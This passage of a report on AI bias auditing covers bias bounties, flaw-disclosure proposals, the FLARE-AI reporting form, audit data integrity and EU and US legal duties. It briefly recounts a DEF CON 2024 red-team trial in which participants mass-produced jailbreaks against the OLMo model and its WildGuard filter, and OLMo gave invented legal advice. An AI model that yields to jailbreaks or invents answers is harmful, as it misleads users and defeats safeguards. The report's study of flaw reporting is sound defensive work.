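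Most contests were open to the public, but the winners mostly had technical backgrounds. The Defense Department's contest required no coding, yet the winner was a security professional, whose findings included discrimination against pregnant women. People without such training can also find bias. In *Exposing AI Bias by Crowdsourcing*, Guo, Venkit and colleagues (2025) analysed prompts from non-expert users and identified reproducible biases in eight categories.

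All five programmes used contests with a fixed end date. Security bounties often run continuously, so they can catch flaws introduced by updates. A two-month contest in autumn would not have caught a flaw introduced by the bank's update in March.

One research project comes closer to patching bias. Kucenko and colleagues describe a method by Globus-Harris and colleagues in which a participant submits a group for which the model performs badly and a better model for that group. An algorithm checks the improvement on separate data, then merges the two models so that errors fall both for the group and overall. In a trial with 83 students in 36 teams, those who combined their own analysis with automated search did better than those who relied on algorithms alone.

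The method cannot correct bias that comes from unrepresentative data, such as repayment records that cover only approved applicants.

### Disclosing flaws that are not vulnerabilities

Bias reports also fit poorly into the system for disclosing security vulnerabilities. Researchers report vulnerabilities to the software's maker, and the non-profit MITRE manages a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). CVE's definition of a vulnerability requires damage to confidentiality, integrity or availability. Cattell and colleagues point out that many important reports of bias do not meet this definition.

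They propose a parallel system for "flaws", meaning unexpected behaviour outside a model's declared purpose and limits. Developers would state the purpose and limits in a model card, which describes what a model is for and how well it works. Suppose the company that sold the bank its model had promised in the card that, among applicants who would repay, approval rates for men and women would differ by no more than 5 percentage points. Someone who had collected 40 doubtful refusals of women could then report a breach.

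The company would first check that the examples supported the claim, then decide whether the behaviour broke the promise. It could reject the report because 40 refusals chosen by the reporter may not represent thousands of decisions. The reporter could appeal to an independent panel, which could examine confidential data that the company would not show the reporter. If the panel accepted the report, software would retest the examples periodically to check whether the flaw had returned.

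An independent panel makes more sense for bias than for most vulnerabilities, because the company may be the only party with enough data to determine whether its system is biased. The proposal's weakness is that it relies on the model card, so if a company promises nothing about fairness, there is no promise to test. Cattell and colleagues would let the card's scope expand to cover common uses that the developer had not listed, but the developer would still write most of the card.

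The proposal had a live trial in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. 495 participants tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and a guard model called WildGuard (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, *To Err is AI*, 2024). The organisers had deliberately made overly ambitious claims in the model card. Participants submitted 200 reports in two days and earned $7,400 of a possible $10,000.

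Reviewers returned most reports at the first check. Many participants had submitted a single prompt that produced a harmful answer, as they would report a single security hole. But people expect a language model to fail sometimes, so the reviewers wanted evidence of systematic failure. They introduced a $50 prize for interesting single cases and kept $500 for systematic ones. Participants then began to mass-produce jailbreaks for $50 each, and the reviewers stopped accepting those at the end of the first day. The stricter rule had frustrated one security engineer, who went on to demonstrate broader failures and earned $2,350 in total.

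A policy researcher asked OLMo for legal advice because its model card implied that it was suitable for all common uses. Some of the answers were wrong or invented, so the reviewers changed the card to exclude legal advice. The trial therefore led to corrections in the documentation, but a warning in a model card does not stop the model from giving legal advice.

The event provided less evidence about bias because most reports concerned ways around the safety filter. The judges came from the model's developer and its safety partner, so the event was a weak test of an independent panel. The reviewers also helped participants in person, which a company with millions of users could not do. McGregor and colleagues recommend a reputation system to filter reports and suggest that a developer should not offer a use if it cannot judge complaints about it.

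### Where people can report a flaw

People who find a flaw in an AI system often do not know where to report it. One participant told NIST, "Where do I report model behavior vs traditional security vulnerabilities? Unclear still." In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found the same uncertainty among AI researchers, many of whom did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels.

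A survey of 12 reporting systems found little consistency. Three allowed anonymous reports, eight coordinated with other organisations, and the forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Four systems covered only a single developer's products. The other eight accepted reports about any system, but two of them, the US security bodies CERT and CISA, took only security problems. A report about the bank's model would therefore be out of place in six of the 12.

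FLARE-AI is the group's own reporting form, and it covers every kind of flaw. Its first questions are whether harm has already occurred and whether someone with bad intentions could use the flaw. For the loan gap, the answers would be yes and probably no, so the form would omit the questions about attackers. The reporter must fill in only six fields and can send the same report to several developers, databases and security bodies.

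Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, and several organisations have agreed to connect to the system. The evidence of use comes from sessions in which security researchers reported real flaws through early prototypes. These sessions revealed confusing terms and missing options but did not measure whether the form led to more reports or faster repairs. The form also does not prepare reports for regulators, so the bank could not use it to meet a legal duty.

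Incident databases collect cases after harm has occurred. The AI Incident Database gathers news stories, and the OECD and MIT run similar projects. According to work cited by Rao and colleagues, each database uses its own criteria. Workshop participants also worried that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. This is a particular problem for bias, because a gap in loan approvals can be detected only after someone has compared thousands of decisions, while a chatbot that insults a customer may make the news the same day. The databases are therefore useful for finding examples, but the number of bias cases in them is a poor measure of how common bias is.

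### Why an audit needs secure data

A company may want its model to pass a bias audit without being fair. Ordinary statistical tests do not guard against this, because they assume the data show how the system really behaves.

The simplest risk is that the audited company chooses the data. A selective sample can mislead an auditor even if every record in it is genuine, according to research cited in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025). A platform can also adjust its answers to appear fair without removing the underlying bias. Meta's outside reviewer faced a similar limit because it worked from counts that Meta supplied.

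A company could also change its model after the audit. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, study a company whose new model must match the old one only on the cases the auditor checked. They prove that a larger audit leaves less room for unfairness in other cases, but eliminates that room only if the auditor checks enough of the cases that matter. The proof assumes the company can shape its model without limit. In tests with ordinary models, unfairness could still increase, but by less than in this worst case.

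The auditor can reduce these risks by drawing a random sample from a complete log that bank staff cannot edit, rather than accepting a sample from the bank. *Deployment and Monitoring of AI systems* recommends using cryptographic hashes, which act as fingerprints of a file, to verify that a deployed model is the intended one. The auditor could record the hash of the model it tested and compare it with the hash of the model in use. Neither measure would detect decisions the bank left out of the log, so the auditor also needs an independent count to check the log against, such as the number of loan applications in the accounts department's records.

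Continuous monitoring makes a later switch harder to hide because it measures the decisions that real applicants receive. But this works only if someone outside the team under scrutiny controls the records.

### Legal duties in December 2026

EU and US law covers parts of this sequence. The table separates duties that apply as long as the system is in use from those that require periodic checks or a report after an event.

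| Rule | Who must act | Duty | Timing | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Providers of high-risk systems | Build in automatic logging | Continuous | Postponed |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Monitor the system and keep its logs | Continuous | Postponed |
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Providers of high-risk systems | Collect and analyse data on performance in use | Continuous | Postponed |
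| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Report serious incidents | After an incident | Postponed |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers and employment agencies | Obtain an independent bias audit of hiring tools | Yearly | In force |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies | Monitor high-impact AI | Continuous | In force |

The Digital Omnibus postponed the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems. According to the National Law Review, the rules will apply to stand-alone systems, such as those used for credit assessment and employment, from 2 December 2027. For systems built into products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a leasing trade association. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* links this grace period to post-market monitoring and the reporting of serious incidents.

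Once it applies, Article 72 of the AI Act will require providers to check throughout a system's life that it still meets the Act's requirements. The amended text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines this monitoring as collecting and reviewing experience from use to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. The Act does not prescribe a fairness measure or how often to calculate one, so a provider could comply with a sequential test or a much simpler periodic comparison.

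Under Article 26, deployers must follow the provider's instructions when they monitor a system, and they must generally keep its logs for at least six months. Six months may be long enough to investigate an attack, but few loans default that soon, so a bank that then deleted its records could calculate approval rates but not error rates. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following their existing rules on internal governance, and financial services law governs how they keep the logs.

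The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, as well as death, serious damage and disruption of critical infrastructure. Discrimination in lending could therefore count as a serious incident even if nobody attacked the system.

The EU's 2024 AI Act gives providers up to 15 days to report most serious incidents, counted from when the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. That date is harder to establish for discrimination than for a server failure. If a monitor flags a 20-point gap between groups in a bank's decisions, the gap is not automatically a breach of discrimination law, since the bank may have a lawful justification. It is unclear whether the 15 days would start when the monitor flagged the gap, when staff confirmed it or when lawyers concluded that it was illegal.

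One reporting duty under the EU AI Act has applied since August 2025. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, must track serious incidents and report them to the European Commission without undue delay. This covers the developer of a large language model in that class, but not a bank with its own credit-scoring system.

New York City has enforced Local Law 144, the best-known US rule on bias audits, since July 2023. An employer may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The audit compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, and the employer must publish a summary. The law sets no maximum gap, so an employer can keep using a tool that shows a large disparity, although other discrimination laws still apply.

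Cattell and colleagues cite this law as an example of relying on periodic audits without a structured way for users to report problems between them. If an employer completed an audit in January and an update introduced a gap in February, the law might not require anyone to measure it until the following January.

US federal agencies have a stricter duty to monitor AI continuously, which Rao and colleagues trace to M-25-21, a 2025 memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget. It applies to "high-impact" AI, which includes systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or access to services. Agencies had until April 2026 to adopt the memorandum's minimum practices, and they must stop using any high-impact system that does not comply unless they have a waiver. A federal loan programme that used the bank's model would therefore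 have to keep checking for harmful effects after each update, but the memorandum does not impose this duty on the bank.
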